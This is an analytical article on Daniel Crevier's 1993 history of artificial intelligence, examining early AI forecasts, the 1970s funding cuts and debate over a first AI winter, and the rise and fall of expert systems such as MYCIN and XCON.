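# Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of artificial intelligence and the field's failed forecasts

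## The book, its author and its reception

*AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* is a history of artificial intelligence research by the Canadian engineer and entrepreneur Daniel Crevier. Basic Books published the 386-page book in April 1993. Crevier follows the field through a little more than thirty years, during which its leaders forecast thinking machines within a few decades, several of them lost much of their government funding in the 1970s, and a commercial boom rose and fell in the 1980s.

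People who judge AI forecasts still use the book. Anyone who forecasts human-level AI (a machine able to do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people do) soon hears that experts forecast the same thing in the 1960s and were wrong. To weigh that objection, one has to know what the experts predicted and when they stopped predicting it. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) investigated this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust such forecasts. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down many of the original predictions. Crevier's book is one of his main sources for the change of mood in the 1970s. Crevier writes that at the end of that decade "the intelligent machine seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s" (p. 196), and that AI researchers seemed to have "learned to guard against exaggerating the accuracy of their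 current theories" (p. 144). The second remark matters as much as the first to a forecaster, because if researchers learned from the early failure, forecasts from 1985 or 2015 come from a different kind of forecaster than those from 1960.

Crevier was an insider in the field. Born in 1947, he received his doctorate in 1974 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), home of one of the three leading American AI laboratories. In 1979 he founded Coreco, a company in machine vision, the branch of computing that interprets camera images. He ran it through the boom and collapse that he describes, and was also teaching at the University of Quebec's engineering school when the book came out.

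### Dartmouth, symbolic AI and the idea of a winter

Most histories of AI start in the summer of 1956, when ten young scientists, some just out of their doctoral studies, met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for a workshop funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, had coined the term "artificial intelligence" the year before to attract research money, as the historian of computing Thomas Haigh explained in an interview written up by the podcast network TWiT as *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term* (2026). The group started from the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

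The conjecture is that if someone can describe what a mind does in enough detail, a computer can do it too. It sets no date, and it could be true even if nobody managed the description for a thousand years. But according to the publisher's description of Crevier's *AI*, the participants expected to live to see programs that could do everything the human mind can do.

The workshop disappointed McCarthy and two other participants, Marvin Minsky and Allen Newell. Only Newell and his collaborator Herbert Simon had a working program to show, a theorem prover they had developed with the programmer J. C. Shaw at RAND, a research corporation set up to support the US Air Force. Fifty years later McCarthy said the main reason the workshop fell short of his expectations was "that AI is harder than we thought", a remark Muehlhauser quotes from a history by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. That sounds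 obvious now, but hindsight bias may be part of the reason. *AI prediction case study 1*, an essay that treats the Dartmouth plan as a forecast and tries to grade it, begins by warning that people readily come to believe that events could only have gone one way and that those present should have seen it.

Symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as symbols and write explicit rules for manipulating them, dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. For example, a programmer might give a program that plans how to stack toy blocks facts such as "block A is on block B" and rules such as "a block with nothing on top of it may be moved". The program then searches for a sequence of permitted moves that ends in the desired stack. It can do this well, but the programmer has already decided what counts as a block and which few facts about the world matter. An ordinary kitchen has no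 such ready-made list of objects and relevant facts. The rival approach, connectionism, trains networks of simulated neurons and leaves more to the training. Haigh points out in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in Communications of the ACM, that four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, were AI specialists (Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon), and all four favoured the symbolic approach.

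An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI research, and interest in it, fall sharply after the field fails to meet expectations. Writers usually count two. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) places the first in the mid-1970s and the second in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and lists the usual explanations, including commercial overpromising, insufficient hardware and brittle engineering. Writers differ on the dates, though. Nilsson dates a boom from about 1975, in the middle of what others call the first winter. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, says achievements of the 1990s heralded the present AI summer, while Haigh, in a later column for Communications of the ACM, writes that the slump after the 1980s lasted two decades. There is no agreed measure of how far funding or interest must fall, and for whom, before a period counts as a winter.

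### What Crevier covers, and what reviewers made of it

Crevier drew on long interviews with leading researchers. In its description, the publisher names Minsky, Simon, Newell, Raj Reddy and Patrick Winston, and calls the book "part intellectual history, part business history". The intellectual history covers the field's roots in philosophy, mathematics, psychology and neurology, and then programs such as SOAR, Cyc and EURISKO. The business history deals with who paid for the work, what they thought they were buying and how the founders feuded.

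In rough outline, the cycle at the centre of the story begins when a program does something impressive on a small, tidy problem. Researchers take the success as a first step towards general intelligence and tell their sponsors so. The method then fails on larger problems, and the sponsors cut back. Some years later, a new method with narrower aims attracts funding again. Crevier describes the first turn of this cycle in a passage from his preface that Muehlhauser quotes. The experiments of the 1960s and early 1970s "were fun to watch", he writes, but it soon became clear that their techniques were good only for "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas". The recovery came with expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules taken from specialists to one narrow task. These had their own boom and disappointment in the 1980s.

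In 1993 the publisher divided the field's results into successes, including expert systems, robotics and chess, and "equally dramatic failures", such as language processing and learning. It said the next step was to teach computers common sense. *Learning to Play* attributes the revival of interest after 2000 to machine learning, with successes in search, vision, speech and robotics, so learning went from a listed failure to the field's way forward. Crevier wrote at a low point for the field and could not have known this would happen, which is worth keeping in mind when reading his book.

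Two short trade reviews give some idea of the book's early reception. Publishers Weekly's reviewer compared the book to "a sermon preached to believers" and expected it to appeal mostly to followers of the AI movement. The reviewer also felt that Crevier's focus on the field's social history softened the shock of his forecast that machines would reason with common sense by about 2020. Hilary Burton of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose review the bookseller Fishpond reproduces, objected to the title. Burton wrote that AI had promised great things that often failed to appear, so the general effect was "more disappointment than tumult". Even the successes had problems, and Burton repeated a Digital Equipment Corporation joke that Xcon, the expert system that configured the company's computer orders, had replaced 75 people and needed 150 to maintain it. Burton did grant that Crevier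 "knows the people, and understands the technology".

One of the two reviewers described a book full of faith and the other a book full of letdowns, and both descriptions fit. Crevier reported that the 1970s had brought the intelligent machine no closer, yet he ended by asking whether people were creating the next intelligent species on Earth. He believed in the field and earned a living near it, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failures, and his account of them deserves some trust. His explanations for the failures need more checking, because a believer will be inclined to think that the goal was sound and that only the schedule was wrong.

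### History from the participants' memories

Interviews were probably the only way to learn some of what Crevier wanted to know. Most of the money for early American AI came from ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department (later DARPA), which supported a few well-connected groups without formal competitive review or a requirement to produce specific results. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, describes contracts awarded on a handshake, which would have left few written records. The roboticist Hans Moravec told Crevier that researchers who had promised ARPA too much felt unable to promise less the next time, something they would not have admitted in a grant proposal.

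Even critics of insider history use such testimony, which shows its value. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Colin Garvey (2018) complains that AI insiders and developers have written most of the histories of AI, usually from a narrowly American point of view, and he lists Crevier's book among them. A few pages later, he quotes Moravec from pages 115 and 117 of Crevier as evidence that overpromising brought on the funding cuts of the 1970s.

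However, Crevier's informants were recalling the 1950s and 1960s with the outcome known, and a person who once made a bold forecast has good reason to remember it as modest. Muehlhauser encountered this problem with Minsky, who denied a notorious forecast that a magazine had attributed to him in 1970 and said in a later interview that his real estimate had been four to four hundred years. Minsky may well have been right, since the magazine article was full of errors, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of him holding the cautious view dates from 1981. Moravec's account has a similar limitation. He could speak for the researchers who made the promises, but someone from ARPA would be a better source on the agency's reasons.

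A second difficulty is Crevier's choice of interviewees. All five whom the publisher names made their careers at MIT and Carnegie Mellon. These were among the laboratories that had received the most from ARPA, so they had the most to lose. Haigh observes that researchers from these places were also the likeliest to give the speeches and write the memoirs from which the field learned its own history. As a measure that did not depend on anyone's recollections, Haigh used the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery. It grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, after what the usual story treats as the darkest years of the first winter. Membership does not measure funding, and Haigh allows that the famous laboratories may have suffered. Still, interest in AI was plainly growing across the discipline while the people Crevier interviewed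 were having a bad decade, and a historian who had talked mainly to them would have had trouble noticing that growth.

Pamela McCorduck had worked in the same way fourteen years before Crevier. Her *Machines Who Think* (1979) set the timeline that most later histories follow, with a long prehistory of automata and a turning point at Dartmouth. She admitted that the account was personal. She was close to some of the early computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon, and Simon's opinions influenced much of the book. Her interview transcripts survive. In June 1975 Shaw, who programmed the theorem prover, told her that he had seen AI as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematics of planning and decision-making that armed forces and large companies used. Simon said much the same on many occasions. McCorduck left this connection almost entirely out of the book, preferring to present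 AI as an ancient human dream that computers had at last brought within reach. Her version makes it hard to see why the military paid for so much of the work, which the officials in charge had promoted as a contribution to logistics, command and control.

Crevier seems to have kept more distance than McCorduck in at least one quarrel. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in a 1965 report for RAND, infuriating the researchers he criticized. McCorduck's chapter on the affair gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus had argued badly and that the field had rightly ignored him. Crevier's account gave him the opposite impression, that Dreyfus had been correct on many counts, though he had sometimes overstated his case and taken an unhelpful tone. Muehlhauser then read the 1965 report and sided with Crevier. This is one reader's judgment of one case, but he could check both accounts against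 the original text, which is rarely possible with a remembered conversation.

Insiders can be frank that their own accounts may be unreliable. Richard Gabriel, who describes himself as "first and foremost an AI person", opened *AI: Winter of Our Discontent* (2024), a talk on the field's history, by advising listeners to ask how reliable the teller of any story is and to decide whether they trusted him.

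Researchers still cite Crevier's book. Shomir Wilson's *NLP Meets the World* (2025) advises language technology researchers on how to talk to journalists without raising expectations that the field cannot meet. Wilson cites two sources for the history of AI winters, using Crevier for the 1970s. An asterisk marks the Crevier citation, as it does other works in the paper that are not known to be peer-reviewed.

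Citing Crevier, Wilson writes that Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, referred to a winter in the 1970s. But Haigh said in the TWiT interview that panelists in the mid-1980s discussions where the phrase "AI winter" first appeared did not mention any earlier winter. He said that later accounts, especially by MIT insiders in the 1990s, applied the label to the late 1970s retrospectively. The write-up does not identify those accounts, but Crevier, who had an MIT doctorate and published his book in 1993, fits the description.

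## Early optimism and the funding cuts, 1956 to 1974

The slump of the 1970s came after a run of bold forecasts. People who cite these forecasts today tend to quote one sentence from each, and in several cases the surrounding text changes what the sentence means.

### What the optimists forecast

In 1957, the year after the Dartmouth workshop, Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell for a meeting of operations researchers. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Computers would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, with some allowance for qualitative statements.

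Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) includes long extracts from the talk that help to explain Simon's confidence. Operations research could deal with problems that could be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, but most of an executive's problems are different. Simon's example was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who is searching for words, not numbers. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, or heuristics, and Simon believed that he and Newell had begun to program computers to do the same. He admitted that successful examples were "still very few". Besides their own theorem prover, he could point to a program that learned to tell an O from an A, another that played a fair game of checkers, a computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and one at the University of Illinois that composed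 music.

The ten-year deadline applied only to the four predictions. Simon also said that machines would come to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date beyond "a visible future". In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon replied that he would make all four predictions again for the same reasons, remarking that "some people never seem to learn", and he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology".

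In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser points out that Simon immediately listed work that people would keep, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser therefore thinks it is unclear whether Simon was forecasting human-level AI.

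This reading is probably too kind to Simon, because his list rests on comparative advantage, the principle that a firm gives each worker or machine the job at which it is *relatively* best. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's illustration from another essay of 1960. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer is better at both jobs. So people could keep every job on Simon's list even if machines outdid them at everything. The list limits only his forecast about employment, not his forecast about technology. In the second essay he expected machines able to fill "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than twenty-five years, and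 said it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities within ten. He thought eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace. Langlois judged in 2002 that the economic analysis had held up remarkably well, but the technical forecast had plainly failed by its own dates.

Marvin Minsky was vaguer about timing. In 1961 Minsky, who was 33 and would live until 2016, said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". By 1967 he had dropped the "may" and was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

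The mathematician I. J. Good gave margins of error for his forecasts and revised them in print. In 1959 he thought a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he picked 1978 as the year when machines would start designing better machines and set off an explosive development in science, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. The expected wait had grown from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970.

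One famous forecast is best left out of the record. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky disowned the forecast, and Crevier reports (p. 96) that he issued a letter denouncing the article. The rest of the article gives little reason to believe Darrach over Minsky. Darrach described Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute whose name he misspelled, rolling along a corridor at about four miles an hour and inspecting each room until it found the platform it had been told to clear. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, later said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computer systems throughout his visit.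 According to Crevier, the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors!" Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and thought the robot could explore the Moon alone for months.

Minsky may still have said something of the kind, but a writer who wants an example of his overconfidence can quote what he published in 1967. Darrach's claim that other researchers said they needed fifteen years has the same weakness as the Minsky quotation, because it also depends on Darrach's reporting.

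In the histories he read, Muehlhauser found two reasons why able people expected so much so soon. Many early researchers believed that the principles behind great chess playing were the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, so they saw progress at chess as progress towards everything else. They also expected to find out how people think within years. According to Hans Moravec, when McCarthy started his AI project at Stanford in 1963, he hoped to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, and that seemed plausible at the time.

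### The doubters, and a survey

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop but did not fully share the field's optimism. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that a computer can imitate any machine that someone can describe exactly, so in principle it could imitate a brain. But nobody could describe exactly the brain's circuitry or how its parts operated. Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job that one could name, and that it could be very difficult to design. In 1963 he predicted remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years but nothing spectacular from simulated neurons. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

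John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, spoke on the same panel and began by admitting that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it assumed computers would stay as they were. Minsky added that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas with more memory, though he doubted it. He also offered to bet that it could eventually read handwriting faster than people. "These are nice bets", Pierce answered, "but how long do we have to wait?" The optimists had arguments that machines could do these things, but their arguments did not establish when.

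The longest case against the field was Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report, which Crevier treated more kindly than McCorduck did. Dreyfus held that the computer is a poor model of human thought because brains and computers work in very different ways. He often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something, and many of those statements, taken literally, have turned out false. Muehlhauser argues from other passages that Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. On that narrower reading, the statements were a good guide to the following decade. Muehlhauser also found that AI researchers barely responded to Dreyfus at the time and, when they did, often misrepresented him in ways that anyone with the report could have detected.

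The views of Shannon, Pierce and Dreyfus don't show what the ordinary researcher thought. Most early AI papers contain no forecast, and people who expect slow progress have less reason to publish one. The best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who ran the AI laboratory at Edinburgh, reported the results in 1973. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 years.

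Nearly three-quarters of them rejected the kind of date that Simon had given in 1960. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, which counts 63 answers, concludes that researchers "didn't just predict 'twenty years' every year since Dartmouth". That seems right, although the survey came sixteen years after Dartmouth and cannot show what the same people would have answered in 1960. Most were still too optimistic, since 59% expected human-level AI within 50 years, or by about 2022. The survey also did not measure respondents' confidence, so it counts firm predictions and guesses equally.

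### Why the demonstrations did not scale

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English, and newspapers wrote of a robot brain. The program had a vocabulary of only 250 words, and its makers had picked the 49 sentences it translated, so they could make sure each word was given the right meaning. In ordinary text, a translator must work out which of a word's several meanings the writer intended, which usually takes some idea of what the sentence is about. If Darrach quoted him correctly, Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, said it took a page of instructions to tell a machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Adding words to the dictionary makes the problem worse because there are more meanings to confuse.

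Simplified test worlds hid another difficulty, combinatorial explosion, which is the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets longer. Suppose a program is looking for the right sequence of steps and has 10 choices at each step. A six-step problem has 10⁶ possible sequences, and a computer that checks a million sequences a second can check them all in one second. A 20-step problem has 10²⁰ sequences, so the same computer would need 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years.

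A computer a thousand times faster can search only three more steps in the same time. But a researcher who sees the program solve the six-step problem at once may reasonably think that the 20-step problem needs only a better computer.

The researchers knew this arithmetic. Minsky used the 20-step case himself in 1961 and gave the remedy. If the program can find four good intermediate goals, it needs only five searches of four steps each. The computer in the example would check those 5 × 10⁴ sequences in a twentieth of a second. This remedy depends on finding the intermediate goals. In a well-defined puzzle, the programmer can often supply them, or a rule of thumb that finds them. For an open-ended problem, choosing the right goals may take most of the intelligence that the program was supposed to provide.

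During the 1970s, theorists defined the difficulty more precisely. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM how AI researchers took up the new mathematics of computational complexity and found that their key problems in planning, learning and reasoning were "NP-complete (or worse)". No known method is fast on every large case of an NP-complete problem, though a program may still do well on many of the cases that matter in practice. This finding made it much harder to hope that one ingenious idea would solve such problems in general.

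### The cuts

Machine translation was the first area to lose its funding. The US government had paid for it since 1954, mainly to read Russian documents quickly. In 1964 the National Research Council set up a committee to find out why progress was so slow. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and that no machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect". The council ended its support after spending about $20 million. Research on neural networks shrank after 1969, when Minsky and Papert published a book proving limits on what the simplest kind could do.

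The large AI laboratories depended on ARPA money. The Mansfield Amendment, usually dated to 1969 (Haigh dates it to 1973), required the agency to fund only research with a direct military purpose. The amendment had little to do with AI; according to Haigh, the Vietnam War had made Congress worry that the military had too much power over university research. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, likewise connects the tighter funding to doubts about defense spending after the war went badly. She credits George Heilmeier, for whom this era of research funding is named, with mediating between the Pentagon's leaders and researchers who preferred to choose their own problems.

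In Moravec's account to Crevier (pp. 115 and 117), the researchers themselves were to blame. Their results fell well short of their first promises, but they felt unable to promise less than the last time, so they promised more. Eventually, Moravec said, some DARPA staff lost patience and talked of teaching the researchers a lesson by cutting their two-million-dollar-a-year contracts "to almost nothing".

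The speech-understanding project at Carnegie Mellon fits Moravec's account. DARPA began a five-year program in 1971 and believed the researchers had promised a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands. The Carnegie Mellon team's system recognised spoken English only if the words came in a particular order. DARPA is usually said to have felt duped and, in 1974, to have cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. But the work must have continued, because Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems when the program ended in 1976. One of them came closer to the original goals than any competitor's system.

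Both explanations are probably true. The law applied to everything the agency funded, so AI laboratories would have faced harder questions in the 1970s even if they had promised very little. But a group that had promised its sponsor general intelligence had few finished military products to offer in reply. Part of the fall in funding came from a war and an act of Congress, and that part is not evidence that the research was failing or a fair basis for judging the forecasts.

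Britain's cuts also had a local cause. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI, and he reported in 1973. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models that helped scientists study the brain. He objected to the ambitious work meant to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence, with robots as its showpiece. He thought this work had fallen far short of its grand objectives, and that a main reason was combinatorial explosion, which would make methods that succeeded on toy problems unworkable on real ones.

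Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution that year, in a program the BBC broadcast as "The general purpose robot is a mirage". McCarthy later protested that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning". He was right, as Minsky's 1961 example shows, and this was a fair answer to any suggestion that Lighthill had discovered something new, but it was a weaker defense of the forecasts. If researchers had known since 1961 that search grows exponentially and that the solution was to find good intermediate goals, they needed some reason to think they would find those goals within ten or twenty years.

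The historian Jon Agar, whose analysis Haigh follows, links the field's early success at raising money to its vulnerability to Lighthill's criticism. AI researchers had blurred the line between particular programs and general intelligence, which let them present narrow results as steps towards the larger goal, so Lighthill only had to deny that the results were such steps. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities, according to the account Muehlhauser quotes, or all but three, according to others.

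### Was there a first AI winter?

Nilsson, who helped lead the Shakey project, agrees that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report made basic research difficult. But he calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept up overall funding from government and industry. On his account, money moved from general problem solving to applied work, so a laboratory could have a terrible decade even though the field as a whole was doing well.

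Haigh goes further and denies that there was a first winter at all. He points to the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Between 1969 and 1978 it grew more than fivefold while the ACM grew by less than half, which suggests that the general expansion of computing does not fully explain the rise. By the end of that period, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The field's international conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977. Haigh also searched a large collection of English books and found that use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" stalled in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age, and then grew steadily through the 1970s. The book search is weak support, because authors attacking AI use the phrase too.

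Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that it remains unclear how, or whether, the Lighthill report's attack on one controversial British laboratory set off an international collapse. He suspects that online summaries have done more than scholarly history to establish the idea of a 1970s AI winter.

Even at the famous laboratories, people's memories do not always match the standard dates. Danny Hillis visited the MIT laboratory as a freshman in 1974, the start of the AI winter in many accounts, and remembered "explosive growth" in the field. He remembered the research itself being in trouble a few years later, when he joined as a graduate student. The laboratory had plenty of new principles and powerful methods, but they did not seem to work on larger, more complicated problems.

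## The expert-systems boom and its collapse, 1975 to 1993

Crevier writes that AI ended the 1970s "older and wiser" (p. 196), though no nearer to an intelligent machine. Researchers had spent two decades looking for powerful general methods of reasoning, and many now thought their programs lacked knowledge. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh quotes a 1983 textbook by Elaine Rich, who wrote that one of the few firm results of the field's first twenty years was "that intelligence requires knowledge".

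Nobody knew how to give a program everything an ordinary adult knows. A specialist's knowledge of one narrow subject looked more manageable, and companies would pay for it. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Herbert Simon, had begun building programs based on such knowledge at Stanford in the 1960s. He maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions.

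### How an expert system works

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which holds if-then rules, and an inference engine, a general program that selects which rule to apply next. MYCIN, which Feigenbaum's group developed at Stanford, diagnosed blood infections. Johnson (1984) quotes one of its rules in *The State of the Art*. If the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is "suggestive evidence" that the organism is bacteroides.

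An engine can use such a rule by starting from a possible answer, a method programmers call backward chaining. To test whether the organism is bacteroides, it finds a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each condition. If another rule has a conclusion about how the organism entered the body, the engine tries that rule's conditions in turn. When it runs out of rules, it prompts the doctor for the missing information.

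R1, later renamed XCON, worked in the opposite direction. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in many combinations, with about 90 components in a typical system, and someone had to check that each order was complete and that the parts would fit together. DEC tried to write a conventional program for this and failed, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon then built R1, which DEC's manufacturing staff used regularly from January 1980. Three made-up rules, much simpler than the real ones, show the method:

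1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no free slot in any cabinet, add a cabinet.
3. If a cabinet has no power supply, add a power supply.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose only cabinet is full. Rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. There is no room for the controller, so rule 2 applies and the engine adds a cabinet. The new cabinet makes rule 3 apply, and the engine adds a power supply. No rule applies after that, so the engine stops. This process is called forward chaining. No programmer had to specify that this customer's disk drive would require a second power supply, because that followed from the rules. A programmer could also add a rule about printers without changing the inference engine.

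R1 also avoided the combinatorial explosion. John McDermott (1980) explained in *R1* that the program's rules contained enough knowledge to pick an acceptable move at every step, so it built a single acceptable configuration directly instead of searching through many. This works only if somebody already knows what to do at each step and can write it down, so most of the effort goes into collecting the rules.

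Feigenbaum called the people who collected the rules "knowledge engineers". They interviewed a specialist, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. R1's first release had 480 rules. Feigenbaum's group also took the medical knowledge out of MYCIN, which left an inference engine, or "shell", that other people could fill with rules about their own subjects.

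### The boom

By 1986 R1 had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98%. Muehlhauser, quoting a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, puts its savings at an estimated $40 million a year. Middlesex University gives $25 million, and Haigh writes that DEC credited XCON and a related system together with a little over $40 million.

Russell and Norvig report that DEC had 40 expert systems by 1988. The chemical company DuPont was using 100 and developing another 500. It saved an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 for each system in use, so R1's savings were far from typical. Nearly every major American corporation had an AI group, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

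The field's main American conference shows how quickly the mood changed. About 800 people attended in 1980, most of them serious researchers and students. In 1984 more than 3,000 came to Austin, Texas, and two-thirds were from outside universities. Companies offered $70,000 to $90,000 a year to senior knowledge engineers, who might have built only a couple of systems. Johnson, who was there, describes scientists dodging corporate recruiters between sessions.

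Governments also funded the field, largely out of fear of Japan. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum, who had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, warned that the United States would lose computing to Japan as it had lost televisions and motorcycles. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". American firms formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), and Britain's Alvey program restored the funding that the government had cut after the Lighthill report.

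DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The agency promised Congress direct military uses, and its plans included self-guided vehicles, an automatic copilot for fighter jets and expert systems for naval warfare. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the initiative was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Researchers had made a similar assumption about the programs of the 1960s.

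### The warning of an AI winter

The Austin conference closed with a panel on the "dark ages" of AI and whether the field could avoid them. *AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, credits Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank with naming the coming slump there. Other accounts of the warning, which Crevier discusses on page 203, name Schank and John McDermott. The entry also summarises Crevier's description of a winter, in which cynicism spreads from AI researchers to the mass media and then to funding bodies, and serious research stops.

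The transcript, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*, fits neither pair. Minsky was not on the panel. John McDermott, who wrote R1, took part but argued against the worry. The moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, described the winter, and the shared surname may explain some of the confusion. He asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation had failed, every startup had gone under and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", so he did not claim to have invented the phrase. He thought even a milder version was unlikely.

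Schank was more worried, and he described a different chain of events from Crevier's. He said large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had often done little more than read a book about AI. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, above the DARPA staff who understood the research. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", but it is the middle link in the chain that the encyclopedia takes from Crevier. Crevier may have had another source, since Minsky was giving a tutorial at the conference and could have said something similar outside the panel.

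John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would give up on the technology. He argued that people who got a helpful program would still be glad to have it even if it fell short of their hopes, and that a company would accept some failed projects as long as others succeeded. When someone in the audience asked for examples of successful systems other than R1, he named several but said he did not know how companies were using them or how much money they saved.

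Another questioner asked about DARPA's speech-understanding program of the 1970s. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, who had not been there at the time, said colleagues had told him that the agency sacrificed the program to newer interests while "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact". He put the chances of a repeat at "nil", a forecast that held for only a few years. His account of the 1970s gives some support to Haigh's view that the cuts were narrower than the usual story suggests.

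The best evidence in the transcript that researchers had learned from their early forecasts is a story Schank told about his own failed forecast. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, adding that fifty years might not be enough.

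### Why the boom ended

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they could go badly wrong on cases their developers had not foreseen. Suppose DEC starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 in the example above still applies, so the engine adds a controller that the customer doesn't need, then a cabinet to hold it and a power supply for the cabinet. A clerk would probably wonder why a small change had made the order so much bigger. The program has no information about what a controller is for, so it can't detect the mistake. MYCIN had the same weakness. As Johnson points out, it had rules about infections but no model of the body and how its organs interact.

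Adding more rules helps only with the exceptions somebody thinks of. In Johnson's example, a program with the rule that all birds can fly needs exceptions for birds with broken wings, newborn birds, dead birds and birds in tiny boxes. Douglas Lenat tried to solve this problem with Cyc, a project at MCC to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading. He estimated this would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without fulfilling that plan, partly because its developers found it impossible to keep so much knowledge consistent.

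Maintenance was expensive even when a system stayed within its subject, because products and procedures change and the rules have to change with them. Burton was joking about XCON's 150 maintainers, but also wrote, in the review on Fishpond, that upkeep had cost far more than expected. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining all its internal expert systems in 1989. Even at $100,000 each, roughly the top salary that Feigenbaum quoted in 1984, they would have cost about $6 million a year. That is well below the lowest estimate of what XCON saved, so DEC probably saved money overall.

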